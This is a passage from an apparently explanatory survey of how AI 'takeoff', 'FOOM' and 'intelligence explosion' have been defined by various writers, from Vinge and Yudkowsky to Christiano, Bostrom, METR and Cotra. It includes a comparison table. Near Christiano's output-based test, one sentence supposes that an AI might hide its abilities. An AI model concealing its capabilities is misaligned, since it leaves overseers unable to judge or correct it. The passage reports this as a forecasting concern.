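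Whether a takeoff seems sudden also depends on what someone measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, its makers publish a paper in a third-tier journal. In the year it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely. A graph of the growth rate would show nothing abrupt, because the rate is the same in both years, but people living through the second year would experience a sudden change.

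Even a precise description of the curve's shape doesn't determine whether a takeoff is hard or soft, because that also depends on the time scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper of August 2026, distinguishes growth that becomes infinite in a finite time from growth that is faster than exponential but remains finite at all times. If A is an AI's ability, the equation A′ = A log A gives the second kind. Starting from 2, ability reaches about 1.1 million after three units of time. That is a hard takeoff by almost anyone's definition if the unit is a day, but Vinge would have called it soft if the unit is a decade.

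The closest early precedent for these definitions is Vinge's 2005 slide, in which a hard takeoff comes "without obvious precursors". His idea is slightly different because it concerns whether people get any warning. A secret project could improve its AI quite smoothly while the public noticed nothing until the end.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, keeps speed, suddenness and mechanism apart by nesting three terms:

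- Rapid capability gain means that AI goes from fairly low impact to astronomically high impact in a short time by the clock.
- A hard takeoff is a rapid capability gain that is also discontinuous.
- An intelligence explosion is a hard takeoff that happens through recursive self-improvement. Bensinger treats FOOM as a synonym for this.

These are the clearest of the later definitions. They mark the start and end of a takeoff by an AI's effect on the world, so nobody has to decide when a machine that is very good at some tasks and very bad at others equals a human. But they don't match the early definitions. If human researchers discovered a new design that took their AI from minor usefulness to superintelligence overnight, and the AI did none of the work itself, Bensinger would call this a hard takeoff but not a FOOM. AISafety.info treats FOOM as "more or less a synonym" of hard takeoff and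 says that a hard takeoff doesn't require recursive self-improvement, so by its definitions this case would be both.

Yudkowsky's 2008 definition of FOOM required the AI to end up far smarter than anything else around. He argued at length that recursive self-improvement would produce this result, but he did not make that process part of the definition. Bensinger did, and he dropped the requirement that the AI have no equals. Several equally able AIs could therefore all go FOOM in Bensinger's sense, but not in Yudkowsky's.

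"Intelligence explosion" has narrowed as well. Good set no time limit, so even a slow series of redesigns would satisfy his argument, though it would hardly meet a later definition that requires a rapid gain. "Recursive self-improvement", however, has widened. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it "very inclusively", for anything from research in which humans still do nearly all the work to research that AI does alone, even if the gains soon die out. If that usage were combined with Bensinger's, the third condition would be very easy to meet.

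Bensinger connects the word FOOM with a nuclear pile going critical, while AISafety.info suggests it is the sound of a substance expanding instantly to a huge volume. No early evidence supports either explanation. Yudkowsky told the story of Fermi's pile in 2006 without using the word. He retold it in the debate on 24 November 2008, five days after Hanson had put "Foom" in a title.

### Bostrom's clock and Christiano's economy

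In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom dropped "hard" and "soft" and sorted takeoffs into three speeds. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, lists them as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). These durations cover the period from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, according to Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group.

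The table shows how four sets of definitions classify the same transition, assuming that everyone starts and stops the clock at the same points.

| Length of transition | Vinge, 2003 | Vinge, 2005 | LessWrong | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | Hard | Hard | Hard | Fast |
| Three months | No name | No name | Hard | Moderate |
| Three years | No name | Soft | Soft | Moderate |
| Thirty years | Soft | Soft | Soft | Slow |

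The sources all give equivalent labels to the shortest and longest transitions, but not to the two in between. They disagree about a three-month transition more than the table shows, because an online textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a slow takeoff as one in which abilities improve "gradually over months or years". That matches the "slow takeoff" in the Singularity Institute's 2001 table. A three-month takeoff can therefore be hard, moderate or slow, depending on the source.

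Bostrom's middle category fills most of the gap that Vinge had left, although a takeoff of several weeks still falls between "days" and "months". His categories are also purely about time. He has a separate formula for what determines the speed, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the problem resists that effort. Intelligence rises at a rate equal to the first divided by the second. Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff mentions neither, so a takeoff that finished within days would be fast even if thousands of human engineers did all the work. It could also happen in many places at once. In this respect Bostrom is closer to Vinge than to the 2008 debate.

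In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano changed the measure of takeoff speed to world output. The essay opens by contrasting a fast takeoff, in which a small group makes a breakthrough, with a continuous and distributed acceleration. Its more exact test for a slow takeoff is that world output must double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and an eight-year doubling must come before the first two-year doubling.

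World output doubles about every 25 years, growing roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. If successive doublings took 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, the takeoff would count as slow, and the whole sequence would last 31 years.

But a slow takeoff can also be very short. Suppose output grows by 3% a year for two years and by 41% a year for the next two, then doubles in the fifth. Output more than doubles over the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow under the main test, even though growth was unusually fast for only two years before the one-year doubling. (It does not meet the companion test if the eight-year doubling has to finish before the two-year doubling starts.) Vinge and Hanson would hardly have called this a soft takeoff, since both had used the term in 1998 for a gradual change, which Hanson put at about a century.

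Christiano's test measures growth in world output, without reference to superintelligence or even AI. It is easier to check than Bostrom's because statisticians already estimate world output, whereas AI Impacts calls the criteria for a takeoff having occurred "generally ambiguous". But output may be a poor guide to what AI can do. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky objects that regulators could keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the software was good enough. An AI might also hide its abilities. In either case the economic figures would stay flat while AI improved, and the takeoff would look more abrupt than it was.

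The early writer closest to this approach is Hanson, who proposed economic growth as the measure of speed in September 1998.

Writers soon mixed the old and new vocabularies. Astral Codex Ten explains Christiano's fast takeoff as "sudden FOOM", though the world economy could fail his test for a slow takeoff without any single AI pulling ahead. The same article describes Yudkowsky's 2008 position as being that the process might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. This fits some of his examples, but his stated timescale excluded years.

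### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

The most faithful recent use of FOOM is in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). The AI researcher Steven Byrnes describes the typical scenario of "a decade or two ago", in which a small team builds a system that goes from "unimpressive" to superintelligence in days, weeks or perhaps months, through recursive self-improvement and with very little computing power. Byrnes himself expects a "sharp localized takeoff" into an "utterly unprepared world".

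"Localized" matches the word "local" in Yudkowsky's prediction of 1 December 2008, and the unprepared world is similar to Vinge's point about missing precursors. The small amount of computing power is harder to find in the earlier texts. In Yudkowsky's 1999 timetable, the AI ran on donated computers across the world, and in "Hard Takeoff" an AI with a thousand processors took over many more through the internet. Byrnes's phrase for the scenario, "brain in a box in a basement", suggests much less hardware than those AIs used.

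A 2026 research note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses "takeoff" much more neutrally. The note is about timelines, or how long it will take to reach AI that can automate coding or outperform human AI researchers. It defines takeoff as "the subsequent time from SAR to ASI and beyond", where SAR is a superhuman AI researcher and ASI is artificial superintelligence.

METR's definition treats takeoff as an interval of any length. This is closest to Vinge's usage, which applied the same noun to fast and slow transitions and distinguished them by adjective. The starting point resembles that of Yudkowsky's "real FOOM", which he expected once an AI could do AI theory as well as researchers do. It is much later than the one in the Singularity Institute's glossary, where a hard takeoff could begin with a prehuman mind. If AI did half of all AI research for five years before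 it surpassed the best researchers, METR would count those years as part of the timeline, not the takeoff. The phrase "and beyond" also sets no end point, so two forecasters could agree about every event and still report different lengths.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, tries to clarify what takeoff speed means in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence that looks ahead from about 2026. Cotra credits the "classic definition", the time from AGI to superintelligence, to Bostrom's 2014 book, but finds both terms "very slippery". People who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a milder kind of AGI, so the takeoff they describe starts sooner and seems to last longer.

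Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology, such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months with little visible effect, then takes months, weeks or even days to produce technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI must also automate the factories and laboratories behind its own hardware, so change is more gradual, but the world still becomes unrecognisable in a matter of years.

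Cotra's measure is closest to the second half of Yudkowsky's definition of FOOM, in which an AI quickly delivers technology that would take humans decades. Unlike Yudkowsky, Cotra doesn't require one AI to be far ahead of everything else, so an economy of roughly equal AIs could score just as highly. Her measure also covers what Max More doubted in 1998, when he argued that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, money and other people. If an AI became superintelligent overnight but then had to wait thirty years for factories, that would be a hard takeoff by the Institute's glossary and a very slow one by Cotra's measure.
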